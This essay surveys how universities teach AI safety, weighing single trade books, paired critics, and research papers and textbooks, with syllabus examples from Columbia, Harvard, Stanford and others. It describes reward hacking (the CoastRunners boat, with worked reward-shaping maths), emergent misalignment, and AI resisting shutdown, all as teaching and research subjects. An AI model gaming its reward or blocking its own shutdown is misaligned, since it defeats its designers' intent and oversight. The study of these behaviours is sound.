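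A chemistry course at the US Air Force Academy comes closer to being built on one book. Knoerzer, Gardner and colleagues replaced the usual first-year textbook with research papers and one popular book, first Kevin Dunn's *Caveman Chemistry* and later *Napoleon's Buttons*, by Penny Le Couteur and Jay Burreson, as they describe in *Primary Literature as the Course Design Centerpiece in a General Chemistry Course* (2025). The book gave them an order for assigning the papers (34 in the first year) and made the course a more unified story. They liked Dunn's historical approach and his jokes. In 2008 they also asked students to buy a conventional textbook, but dropped it after students complained that it was a waste of money.

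The arrangement took a lot of work because popular chemistry books don't contain enough chemistry. The instructors wrote a supplement for every chapter and recruited from the top 5 per cent of incoming students. They think the success of such a course depends on the papers, not the book. An AI course could copy the design and use Russell or Christian to structure the readings, but the book would then serve to introduce the research, a more modest role than Dorst gave Bostrom.

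Two humanities instructors defend assigning whole books in *The Reading Struggle Meets AI* (McMurtrie, 2025), an article in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. Eileen G'Sell, who teaches writing at Washington University in St. Louis, assigned all of Kyle Chayka's *Filterworld*, a trade book on how algorithms affect culture. Some students complained, mostly because they weren't used to books with chapters, while others told her they knew they needed to learn that kind of concentration. She doesn't regret assigning it and thinks instructors with the time and resources should do the same. Troy Spier of Florida A&M University has had good discussions of two popular nonfiction books, but he is convinced that students read them only because the exam has an essay question on them.

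### Whether students would read it

A lot of research supports Spier's suspicion. *It's a lot to take in* cites Burchfield and Sappington, who examined surprise reading quizzes that 910 psychology students at a small southeastern university took between 1981 and 1997, and found that reading declined over the period. In a 2004 study that Starcher and Proffitt review, 27.4 per cent of undergraduates finished the reading before class and about 70 per cent before a test. For master's students the figures were 54 and 84 per cent.

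Other studies rely on students' own reports. In *College textbook reading assignments and class time activity*, Aagaard, Conner and Skidmore surveyed 105 undergraduates, and about half said they read what their instructors assigned from the textbook. The Teaching Professor describes a genetics course in which students reported on their reading every week. 54.4 per cent said they had done none of it before the lecture and 33.3 per cent said they had done some, which leaves about one in eight who might have done it all.

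Even those answers probably overstate how much students read. Hoeft (2012), in *Why University Students Don't Read*, studied two sections of a first-year seminar, where 46 per cent of students said they did the reading. Only 55 per cent of that group, or about a quarter of the class, could show the most basic comprehension of it.

Chatbots have made skipping the reading easier. Timothy O'Malley, a theologian at Notre Dame, told Fortune (2026) that he used to assign 25 to 40 pages per class and students either did the reading or admitted they had struggled, but that many now hand it to an AI and miss the point. *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (2025), an analysis of 124 sessions in which undergraduates used AI tools with their assigned reading, found that the students read more passively over several weeks. A famous trade book is especially easy to skip this way, because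 a chatbot can probably summarise *Superintelligence* without the student uploading any of it.

A single book is a reasonable amount of reading. The *Superintelligence* hardcover has 352 pages, including the notes and index. Over Dorst's eight weeks, that comes to 44 pages a week, or 22 for each class meeting. This is below O'Malley's old range and close to the 20 pages that Adam Kotsko of North Central College in Illinois told McMurtrie he thinks he can now make the norm.

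The bigger problem is that a book's argument builds from chapter to chapter, which suits a diligent class but makes the book a risky choice for an ordinary one. A student who skips Bostrom's chapter 7 may not see why Bostrom expects disaster in chapter 8, while skipping an article affects only one class. If students read half the chapters at random, only about one in eight would read all three chapters of a three-chapter argument. In practice, many students probably begin well and then give up, which is worse when a book's conclusions come at the end.

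The best reply is that instructors can get students to read more. In a second study, Hoeft found that quizzes and graded journals greatly increased reading among first-semester students, and students surveyed by Aagaard and colleagues named in-class quizzes among the things most likely to make them read. Dorst used quizzes, and Lens Academy uses recall exercises. Instructors can also have students annotate an electronic text together. *Encouraging Completion of Assigned Reading*, Washington University in St. Louis' guidance for its faculty, includes a result reported by Eric Mazur, a Harvard physicist who helped found a company that sells software for this: more than 90 per cent of students read all but a few of their assignments. An instructor would need a licensed electronic copy of the book, though. Lens Academy couldn't put Yudkowsky and Soares' book on its own platform for copyright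 reasons.

None of these methods requires building a course on one book. But Liz Norell, who surveyed students and ran focus groups on reading at the University of Mississippi, told McMurtrie that students' biggest complaint by far was that classes rarely discuss the assigned reading. Students there said they did about half of their reading. A class that spends eight weeks on one book will almost certainly discuss it, while an instructor who assigns four articles a week may not get to all of them.

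Some evidence also suggests that students like whole books. *Incorporating Online and In-person Book Clubs into Sociology Courses* (Wyant and Bowen, 2018) describes eight sections at a large public university in which students read complete nonfiction books, some written for general readers. It cites earlier scholars who argue that such books give students a "shared reality" to discuss. In one class, 31 students rated their enjoyment of the book at 4.5 out of 5, but the online discussions at only 3.3. Exam scores on the books were fairly high, but there was no comparison section without a book. Each group of students also read a different title, so the study supports reading a whole book but offers little support for having everyone read the same one.

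### Whether one book fixes the frame

Even students who read every page may come away thinking that the author's questions are the only ones that matter. Rollins's course illustrates this with a main author, Kaplan, who leans the other way from Bostrom. Kaplan's subject is work, and in a second book, which Rollins recommends and quotes at length, he compares fear of superintelligence to worrying that aeroplanes will learn to build nests. Students look up how automation threatens their intended career and give their final presentation on how AI will affect it. Their vocabulary test includes "forged laborers" and "synthetic intellects", terms which Rollins admits are Kaplan's own and not in general use. Urban's essay briefly introduces the opposite view in week 1, but extinction hardly comes up again until *Frankenstein*.

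Rollins was already worried about jobs, so the book may reflect his frame more than it created it, which partly answers the objection. Whoever picks a set of twenty articles also chooses a frame, and students may find that one harder to notice because no single author is answerable for it. With one book, they at least know whose view they are getting. An instructor can also change the frame by changing the book, as Taciuch did at George Mason when he went from Bostrom to Russell to Kurzweil.

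Dorst's course answers this objection better by teaching students other concepts before they meet the author's. His students had six weeks of Turing, Searle, Dennett and the IQ debate to use against Bostrom. But this background helps them find faults only in what Bostrom discusses. The schedule includes neither GPT-3, which had been public for about eight months when the class began, nor bias in hiring and bail decisions, which researchers had been arguing about for years. To see what Bostrom should have covered, students also need to read someone who disagrees with him about what matters.

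## The case for assigning the books beside their critics

Dorst prepared his students for Bostrom with readings that didn't respond to him. Turing, for example, died sixty years before *Superintelligence* came out, so the class had to turn his ideas into objections themselves. Assigning Bostrom's critics spares students some of that work. Critics can also show beginners which of an author's claims other specialists dispute, which is hard to learn from the book alone. Cover endorsements won't help much, since these authors praise one another's books.

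Instructors can assign a whole book and follow it with rebuttals, as Taciuch did with *Human Compatible* in fall 2024. They can also assign an excerpt in the same week as the book's critics. An excerpt leaves more time for the critics but omits part of the argument they are criticising.

### Columbia's four meetings on *Superintelligence*

Chad DeChant taught *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (DeChant, 2018) to computer science students at Columbia in spring 2018. He required students to have taken at least one advanced course in AI or a related field and warned them to expect far more reading, writing and discussion than usual in the department. He assigned three books: *Superintelligence*, Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, and *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.

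The class read Bostrom's book first and finished it in less than two weeks. The Columbia University schedule lists chapters 1 to 5 for 24 January, chapters 6 to 10 for the next two meetings and chapters 11 to 15 for 5 February. Dorst later spent eight weeks on nearly the same material.

Two critics accompanied the first five chapters. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had argued in *Technology Review* that understanding intelligence gets harder the further researchers go, so machines wouldn't surpass people nearly as soon as Ray Kurzweil predicted. But Allen wrote in 2011, three years before *Superintelligence* appeared, and he was disputing Kurzweil's date. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a date, so a student could accept everything Allen wrote and still think a superintelligence would be very dangerous whenever it arrived.

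Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was a better match. In a series of blog posts that he had begun only three weeks before the class, he argued that a machine's ability to improve itself doesn't guarantee runaway growth. Bostrom's fourth chapter is about exactly this. He treats the speed of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving a system, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve:

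dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O the effort and skill, and R the recalcitrance. If the system does most of the work of improving itself, O rises in proportion to I. Intelligence then grows exponentially if R stays constant. If R also rises in proportion to I, because the easy improvements come first, intelligence grows only linearly. If R is inversely proportional to I, growth is proportional to I squared and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time, the only one of the three cases that is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Students who read Bostrom and Felten together could see that much of their disagreement is about R, which neither of them could measure.

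For 31 January, DeChant added a paper on AI policy by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and a 2016 Stanford panel report that found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity. The word "imminent" makes this another objection about timing. Bryson gave a guest lecture in late March, but by then the topic was whether robots could deserve rights.

The class spent four of its 27 meetings on *Superintelligence*. It then covered regulation and jobs (with a guest lecture by the economist Joseph Stiglitz) and spent three meetings on Eubanks's account of how automated systems treat poor Americans. It returned to safety on 19 March with two technical papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The later topics gave students other dangers to compare with Bostrom's, but a chapter on welfare software is not evidence against his argument about superintelligence.

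The most direct exchange on the schedule came in April and concerned autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre had written in *IEEE Spectrum* that people shouldn't fear "slaughterbots", the tiny killer drones of a campaign film, and Stuart Russell and colleagues had published a reply. Russell could answer Scharre's points, and students could judge whether he succeeded. The critics assigned with *Superintelligence* offered no such exchange.

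### A few pages each at Queens College

A philosophy instructor at Queens College, City University of New York, planned a fall 2023 course using much shorter excerpts from the books. In *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, she explains that her students would know nothing about how AI works, might have little background in philosophy, and might never have heard of effective altruism, the movement that produced much of the early concern about AI risk. She wanted to combine philosophy, AI safety and the social study of science and technology, the fields she had trained in, and to avoid copying a well-known online AI safety curriculum. She also hoped some students would consider careers in AI safety research.

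Her students would read the first 16 pages of *Superintelligence* in week 1, with 27 pages of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Week 6 included "Paths to Superintelligence", the title of Bostrom's second chapter. She also assigned pages 140 to 152 of *Human Compatible* and, later, Russell's discussion of the misuse of AI. In the American hardcover, pages 140 to 152 run from the end of one chapter into the next, where Russell begins answering people who deny the risk. So students would read Russell's answers, but the schedule includes nothing by the people he was answering.

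The reading list has far more authors than views. In the weeks on superintelligence and its goals, students read Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Steve Omohundro and Stuart Armstrong, all of whom think the danger is serious. Elsewhere, the list includes other perspectives, such as a taxonomy of harms from language models and a chapter by Sheila Jasanoff on risk and responsibility, but these raise different questions and don't reject the main argument.

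Commenters noticed the gap. One suggestion on the forum was "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", in which the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in machine intelligence would probably slow as good ideas became harder to find. Another was Joe Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI, which sets out the case for concern step by step. Elsewhere, a reader who largely agreed with the instructor asked whether students could tell uncontroversial facts from the instructor's best guesses. Somebody else proposed adding articles by Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who thinks fears of extinction are misplaced.

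Instructors have more criticism to choose from now than in 2023, when other readers had reason to doubt that there was much good work to assign. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who took the danger seriously, wrote that year in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that he couldn't find an equally deep work arguing that the risks were ordinary ones. Since then, Thorstad's paper has come out in a philosophy journal, reviewers have published many objections to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have written "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) as an alternative to the superintelligence view. Curl summarises their case in *AI Policy and the Legal System*, a set of slides for law students. They argue that AI's effects on society depend on how quickly people adopt it, and that the outside world limits how good any system can get at forecasting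 or persuasion. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be as transformative as electricity.

An instructor can also ask a balanced question and then assign readings from one side. Open Casebook's *Threat 1*, part of a template for a law course, includes a question about why concerns about AI safety might be overblown and why people might underappreciate them. But the first two required readings, a paper by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika and a short article on the control problem, mainly help students answer the second half.

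### One chapter and two replies at King's

Morgan Tait's winter 2026 course at King's University College in Ontario, which required no background in philosophy or AI, is the clearest example of pairing. For the 10 March unit, titled "Superintelligence: If We Build It, Will Everybody Die?", Tait assigned excerpts from chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Russell's paper "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" and "AI Armageddon?" by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning.

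Students could compare three positions in one sitting. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely. Russell agrees that the standard way of building AI is dangerous but proposes a different one, and Marcus has long doubted that deep learning alone will lead to human-like intelligence. Russell is especially useful because he shows students that someone can take the danger seriously without concluding that everyone will die.

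Students also did not have to buy anything, because Tait provided every reading online or as a PDF. That removes one excuse for not reading, and a $30 hardcover would be hard to justify for a single chapter. Students wrote 250-word expositions and a 1,500-word final paper, so they could pass the course without writing about superintelligence.

Criticism can also become outdated. In January, Tait's class read a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, in which Marcus and Ernest Davis describe the limits of deep learning. The book came out in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Some of its general complaints may still be right, but a lecturer would have to check which of the failures it describes still occur in current systems. Otherwise students would be using evidence from 2019 to judge a book published in 2025.

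### What students miss when they read one chapter

In chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to do what people reward will probably end up wanting something else. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no energy.

A student who starts at chapter 4 has two obvious objections: programmers can simply write in the goals they want, and a machine doesn't want anything. Chapter 2, "Grown, Not Crafted", answers the first by explaining that engineers train an AI and don't write its behaviour. Chapter 3, "Learning to Want", answers the second by arguing that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as if it wanted things, whatever is or isn't going on inside. A student who skips these chapters may reject chapter 4 over an objection the book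 has already answered. Another may accept it without noticing that it depends on two disputable claims, which is worse, since the course should teach students to find such claims.

The excerpt also doesn't reach the book's conclusion. Even if an AI wants strange things, it doesn't follow that it would harm anybody or that people would lose a fight with it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for both claims in chapters 5 and 6, which Riley's students at Bucknell covered along with chapters 3 and 4.

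Lectures can fill these gaps, and Tait's probably did. On 20 and 27 January the class covered, in non-technical terms, gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's numbers in training. The topic for 3 February was what it means to have goals, under a heading that included "grown, not built". The readings were Lance Elliot's "The AI Paperclip Apocalypse" and a piece by Daniel Dennett on Darwin. Dennett's "free-floating rationale" is a reason that explains a creature's behaviour although no one has ever had it in mind. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest for a good evolutionary reason that it knows nothing about. This is close to the point of chapter 3, and arguably easier to grasp. A week before chapter 4, students read Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", which argues that almost any final goal would give an AI reasons to acquire resources and prevent people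 from switching it off. The syllabus doesn't describe these classes and readings as a substitute for the missing chapters, but they cover much of the same ground.

A lecturer can bring the premises up to date and raise objections to each one as it comes. Lectures may also reach more students than two extra chapters would, because few students do the reading. But students then have only the lecturer's version of the premises, and five weeks passed between the class on goals and chapter 4. If that version is weaker than the authors' own, Marcus's objections will succeed too easily, and nobody in the room may notice. An instructor with time for only one extra chapter should probably assign chapter 3, because more students will doubt that a machine can want things than will doubt that engineers train it.

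### Harvard Law School's three camps

Harvard Law Today's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026) introduces a course on the "values, incentives, and anxieties driving artificial intelligence", but its headline and summary list no readings. The school offered a course the previous spring with almost the same division into idealists, alarmists, and skeptics. That course has a more detailed description, though it may not be the same course.

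According to Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the spring class studied accelerationists, who expect AI to improve life dramatically; safetyists, who worry about catastrophe; and sceptics, who doubt the grand claims and want attention on existing problems such as bias. After an intensive technical introduction, students examined each group's assumptions through legal texts and discussion with guests from each camp, whom they could ask follow-up questions. The description mentions no trade book, and the full schedule was on a course website for enrolled students.

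The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, complains in *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences* that the camps too often "speak past one another", so it gave each camp one speaker at the event. Its series of talks, *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, looks less even. Two of the five titles concern catastrophic risk or "safe AI" and none mentions bias or other existing harms, though the speakers may well have discussed them.

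Curl's slides, which credit the scheme to the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, divide people by whether they expect AI to be good or bad and whether they think it has precedents. This adds a fourth group, the "normalists", who expect AI to be beneficial in the way earlier technologies were. Narayanan and Kapoor have no obvious place among the original three. Some serious people will fall outside the camps however many an instructor chooses.

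### Whether pairing suggests an even split

Students assigned one author and one critic may think that experts are evenly divided. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested a similar effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He gave people figures showing how a panel of economists had answered various policy questions. Participants who also read a comment from an economist on each side saw less difference between the questions on which nearly all the economists agreed and the questions on which they were divided. These participants had the correct numbers, so an instructor can't fully solve the problem by telling students how many experts hold each view.

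AI experts really are divided. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but the median answers were only 5 to 10 per cent. A class that reads Yudkowsky and Soares beside someone who calls extinction hype hears from both ends of the range but misses the large group in between. Tait's inclusion of Russell helps fill that gap.

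Some instructors aim for balance on principle. In its 2026–27 catalogue, Harvard Law School (2026) describes the readings in a seminar on abortion as "roughly balanced as to viewpoint" and tells students that they will disagree with some of them. Balance suits a question on which people differ largely because of their values. But much of the argument about AI is over facts, such as whether training can give a system goals nobody intended, and evidence may eventually favour one side. If it does, an instructor should stop balancing the readings, at least on that point.

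Psychologists have studied two-sided messages since the Second World War, but mostly to find out what persuades people. In early 1945, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield had American soldiers listen to a broadcast arguing that the war against Japan would last at least two more years (*Experiments on Mass Communication*, 1949). One version gave only arguments for a long war, and another also mentioned arguments against. The two were about equally persuasive overall, but the two-sided version did better with men who had expected a short war and with those who had finished high school, which suggests that it would suit most university students.

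Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) then tested what happens when listeners hear the other side later. Students heard a one-sided or two-sided argument that the Soviet Union wouldn't be able to produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. A week later, some of them heard the opposite case, which wiped out almost all the effect of the one-sided version but little of the effect of the two-sided one. Students who read a book on AI risk will meet people who think it is nonsense, so even an instructor who wants to convince them has a reason to assign critics.

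Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 studies in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999). Messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments persuaded slightly better than one-sided messages, while those that raised them and left them unanswered persuaded slightly worse. An instructor who isn't trying to persuade anyone can disregard the second result. The first is a reason to be careful with a book like *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell quotes his opponents and then answers them. Students who have read only Russell's account of the other side may feel that they have heard both.

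There is also some evidence that people learn more from refutation texts, which state a common misconception and explain why it is wrong. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined experiments comparing these texts with ordinary ones and found an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations. That is a worthwhile gain, but the experiments mostly concerned questions scientists have already answered. The method can't settle whether Yudkowsky or Marcus is right, though it could help an instructor correct the belief that engineers write a language model's behaviour line by line.

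None of these experiments tested a class that reads a book and then a separate critic, so they support pairing only indirectly. In the wartime study, both broadcasts left out an argument that many soldiers had thought of, that the Soviet Union might help defeat Japan. The men noticed the omission more in the version that claimed to consider both sides, and that version worked less well on opponents who thought the missing argument important. Students who already believe chatbots are overrated will probably react the same way if the only critic they read is Paul Allen on Kurzweil's dates.

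## The case for teaching from papers and textbooks instead

Critics can show students where a book's argument is weak, but they can't update its facts or give students practice in the methods behind it. Several technical courses on AI safety avoid both problems by assigning research papers and textbook chapters. There is a good case for this approach, which treats a trade book as background reading at most.

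AI changes too quickly for books to stay current. Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who teaches Harvard's course, gives an example in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects rapid progress, had put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If a specialist can be that wrong about the next few years, an author has little chance of writing a book that stays accurate through a decade on a reading list.

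Papers also prepare students to do research. A trade book can report that an experiment worked, but readers won't find out how much the result depends on the model or the wording of a question unless they run the experiment themselves. Without exercises, a student can enjoy a chapter and agree with it but never discover that they misunderstood it, whereas a wrong homework answer would make the misunderstanding much harder to miss.

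Under this argument, a trade book's role is roughly to interest students in taking a course. When Chooi, Siwek and Wang wrote up the first lecture of Harvard's course, they explained why they had enrolled, and one of them had come to it after reading *The Alignment Problem* over the summer.

### Replicating papers at Harvard

Barak first taught the graduate course CS 2881R in autumn 2025. To apply, students had to complete a "Homework Zero" in which they replicated a variant of a result called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Barak offered applicants up to $40 towards their computing costs.

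The course's head teaching assistant describes it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Of the 274 people who filled in an interest form, fewer than 70 ended up in the class. For the midterm, students recreated one of five suggested papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. For the final project, they wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. One group, listed on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), studied "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits, such as a liking for owls, by training on that model's apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers.

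The assistant's first reason for this design is that recreating a paper's main figure is hard to do but easy to grade, and the twist stops students from simply having a coding agent rerun the original code. Its second reason is that the work could help research. Many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and the assistant thinks universities can help by finding out when such results fail to hold, which is work no trade book can offer students.

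Barak's stated aims are different but compatible. He wanted to focus on measurement, because researchers have repeatedly managed to improve whatever they could measure, and on scale. He wanted students to ask whether each danger, and each proposed remedy, gets better or worse as AI systems grow. None of the five trade books appears among the readings for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), and he doesn't explain their absence. For the class on how companies train language models, he assigned five papers, the oldest from 2022 and the newest, on the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, from 2025.

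The 2026 version shows how easily such a course can change. In 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, lectured on ways of attacking AI systems. When he returned a year later, his topic was "Cyber Capabilities", according to the lecture notes Barak (2026) collected. The class on AI systems that improve themselves moved from sixth to fourth in the course, and the one on economics from ninth to fifth. Guests' availability may explain some of the reordering, but Barak could make all these changes without waiting for a publisher.

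Students liked the course. In the official evaluation (Harvard, 2025), 66 per cent of the 35 who answered rated it excellent, and its average of 4.43 out of 5 was well above the department's 3.99. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written during the term, Barak reported that the short experiments students presented at each lecture were working well. But these students had competed for their places, so their ratings are a poor guide to how a required course would go. The staff enforced the reading only lightly, and even with these students, the head teaching assistant would enforce it a bit more next time.

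Some students also wanted more encouragement to challenge guest speakers and contested claims in the research. Several of the guests worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and Barak discloses his own job at OpenAI on the course page as a potential conflict of interest. A reading list of papers therefore also reflects a point of view, partly because AI companies write many of them.

### What other technical courses assign

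Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* starts from two questions that any reader of Bostrom might ask: why an AI would not do what its operator intends, and why the operator couldn't just shut it down. The instructors put "special emphasis on formalizing ideas", so students read papers that turn the questions into mathematics. "The Off-Switch Game", for example, works out when a machine that is unsure what its operator wants does better by letting the operator switch it off. Stuart Russell co-wrote that paper and another on the list, so students study some of the ideas in *Human Compatible* with their proofs. They then write an opinion, review or research paper. The course leaves out bias, misinformation and governance, topics that a politics student might care about most.

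Daniel Brown's autumn 2023 course at the University of Utah, *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, mixed papers with textbook chapters, including one from Russell and Norvig. Three homework assignments gave students practice with methods for learning what people want, such as training a model on human ratings. Only one class, on 20 November, covered existential risk. A student who wanted to know whether AI might kill everybody would have learned much more from any of the five trade books, which is a drawback of the technical approach.

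In UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), eight homeworks counted for 40 per cent of the grade and a final quiz for another 25, so students couldn't do well with only a general impression of the subject. Slides from a 2022 class at Princeton mention *Superintelligence* under "Some historical notes", as one of the works that AI alignment grew out of. The class then moved on to what researchers had learned from language models.

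### The boat that never finishes

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a famous example that shows what an exercise can add to a story. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

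The story alone teaches quite a lot. Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025) compares what the designers intended with what the boat did, and the difference is clear. Students also learn that the training worked well, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

But a story can give students the wrong idea. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people confuse reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, with reward seeking, which means reasoning about what would be rewarded and acting on it. The boat hacked its reward without any such reasoning. A student who hears only that it "found a loophole" may well think it cheated on purpose.

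The following simplified version uses invented numbers as an illustration. Finishing the race pays 10 points once and ends the game, while circling pays 1 point per step for as long as it continues. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, and here each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.95. Circling forever is then worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20

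Finishing is worth 10 at most, so a fully trained boat never finishes. Circling for a while before crossing the line doesn't help, because the total after *k* steps of circling is 20 − 10 × 0.95ᵏ, which is always below 20.

Students can now try to fix the problem, most obviously by offering a bigger prize. Any prize above 20 works if the boat is already at the line. If the line is *n* steps away, with no points on the way, the prize has to exceed 20/0.95ⁿ, which is about 33 for ten steps and 56 for twenty. A designer who tested a prize of 25 with the boat close to the line would see it finish and might think the problem was solved, but the same boat would circle if it started five steps away.

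Changing the discount factor helps only when the boat is close to the finish line. At the line, any factor below 0.9 makes 10 points now worth more than circling forever. But a lower factor also reduces the value of a prize that is still some steps away, and from four or more steps away, no discount factor makes racing for a prize of 10 worth more than circling. Few students would guess this from the story.

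A time limit is worse because it hides the fault. Suppose the game stops after 100 steps and the boat can circle right beside the finish line. Its best strategy is to collect points until the last moment and then cross. The boat would finish every race, so an inspector who checked only for that would pass it.

There is a better repair. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal. They note that shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". To make one, the designer gives every position a positive number, Φ, which is higher nearer the finish, and pays the boat this much for each move:

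0.95 × Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

When students add up these rewards along a route, discounting as before, all the terms cancel except those for the start and the end. A lap of the lagoon that returns to its starting point has a slightly negative total, so the boat no longer gains by circling. The rewards encourage it to head for the finish, and the designer didn't have to foresee that it might circle the lagoon.

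Students who can program can check their answers. Leike and colleagues built a boat race for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), with four arrow tiles on a track around a wall. Entering an arrow tile in the right direction adds 3 to the reward, and every step subtracts 1. A boat circling the track alternates between gaining 2 and losing 1, and so does a boat stepping on and off the same arrow, so the reward doesn't favour completing laps. An agent trained on this reward alone learns to step on and off the same arrow by itself, according to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026). The board has only 25 squares, so students could probably repeat the experiment on a laptop.

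Stories and calculations can go together. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, opens with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. The mathematics can also be taught outside graduate seminars. *Reward Hacking*, Hasegawa-Johnson's slides for a general AI course at Illinois, includes mathematical models of the problem.

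### A textbook on the same subject

For students who can't follow research papers, the closest substitute for the five books is Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. It covers more kinds of danger than any of them. Its opening chapter deals with malicious use, races between AI developers, careless organisations and rogue AIs, according to its contents page. Bostrom, Russell, and Yudkowsky and Soares write mostly about rogue AIs. The eight chapters listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online also include safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems, which the trade books cover only briefly. A politics student could learn from it why companies might race even if all of them would rather slow down.

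The textbook has 543 pages, more than any of the five books, so few classes will read it all. But it doesn't build a single long argument, so an instructor can skip chapters, and the digital edition is free. Because the book is for beginners, an instructor will probably have to add any programming tasks or calculations like the one about the boat race.

Hendrycks posted the full text in November 2024, so it is newer than every book in the group except *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of it must have been written earlier, because the Center for AI Safety had scheduled an online course based on it for that July. Like the trade books, it predates the agents of 2026. A free Coursera course, which Hendrycks calls an "abridged and updated version", partly makes up for this, but it has only three modules.

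A textbook can also take sides. In an endorsement printed in the front of Hendrycks's book, Barak praises it as an exposition of "the case that AI raises catastrophic risks" and recommends it even to people who disagree with some of the arguments. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* lists the textbook alongside *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and the Yudkowsky and Soares book. The organisation also campaigns. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, it led a statement on the company's risk-taking that now has more than 1,000 signatories.

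None of this makes the textbook unreliable. But readers can tell from a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they are about to read an argument, which they can't tell from *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Instructors who switch to the textbook to avoid advocacy should tell students who wrote it.

### Prerequisites and the age of papers

Most students don't meet the prerequisites for a course like Harvard's. Besides proofs and probability, Barak requires information theory, Python and the ability to train a basic neural network. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day intensive course, has prerequisites in probability, optimisation, machine learning and Python. Stanford recommends a graduate course in machine learning and a second course that studies agents. Riley's sociology students at Bucknell would not have the background for any of these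 courses.

Motivation also matters. The head teaching assistant of the Harvard course doubts it would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it played down grades and relied on students wanting to learn. A few undergraduates can manage, since second- and third-years contributed to the 2026 student notes, but they are hardly typical. The course also had four teaching fellows and up to $500 for each final project, which a philosophy lecturer working alone does not have.

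Papers date quickly too. In 2023 Utah's students learned how companies train chatbots from a 2022 paper and OpenAI's blog post on ChatGPT. Two years later, Harvard's students read about models trained to reason at length before they answer. An experimental paper describes particular models, and the companies may withdraw them before the next class arrives. Barak can replace a paper in an afternoon, but somebody has to do this every year and know the literature well enough to choose replacements. An outsider would find this hard, especially as much of the early work on alignment appeared on blogs and forums.

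Mathematical papers last better. The reading list for the University of Pennsylvania's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course, includes a 1955 paper by the economist John Harsanyi on combining people's preferences. Its theorem is still true, although researchers may lose interest in the question. Small test problems can also last. Leike and colleagues designed their boat race in 2017, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses it to test agents built on language models.

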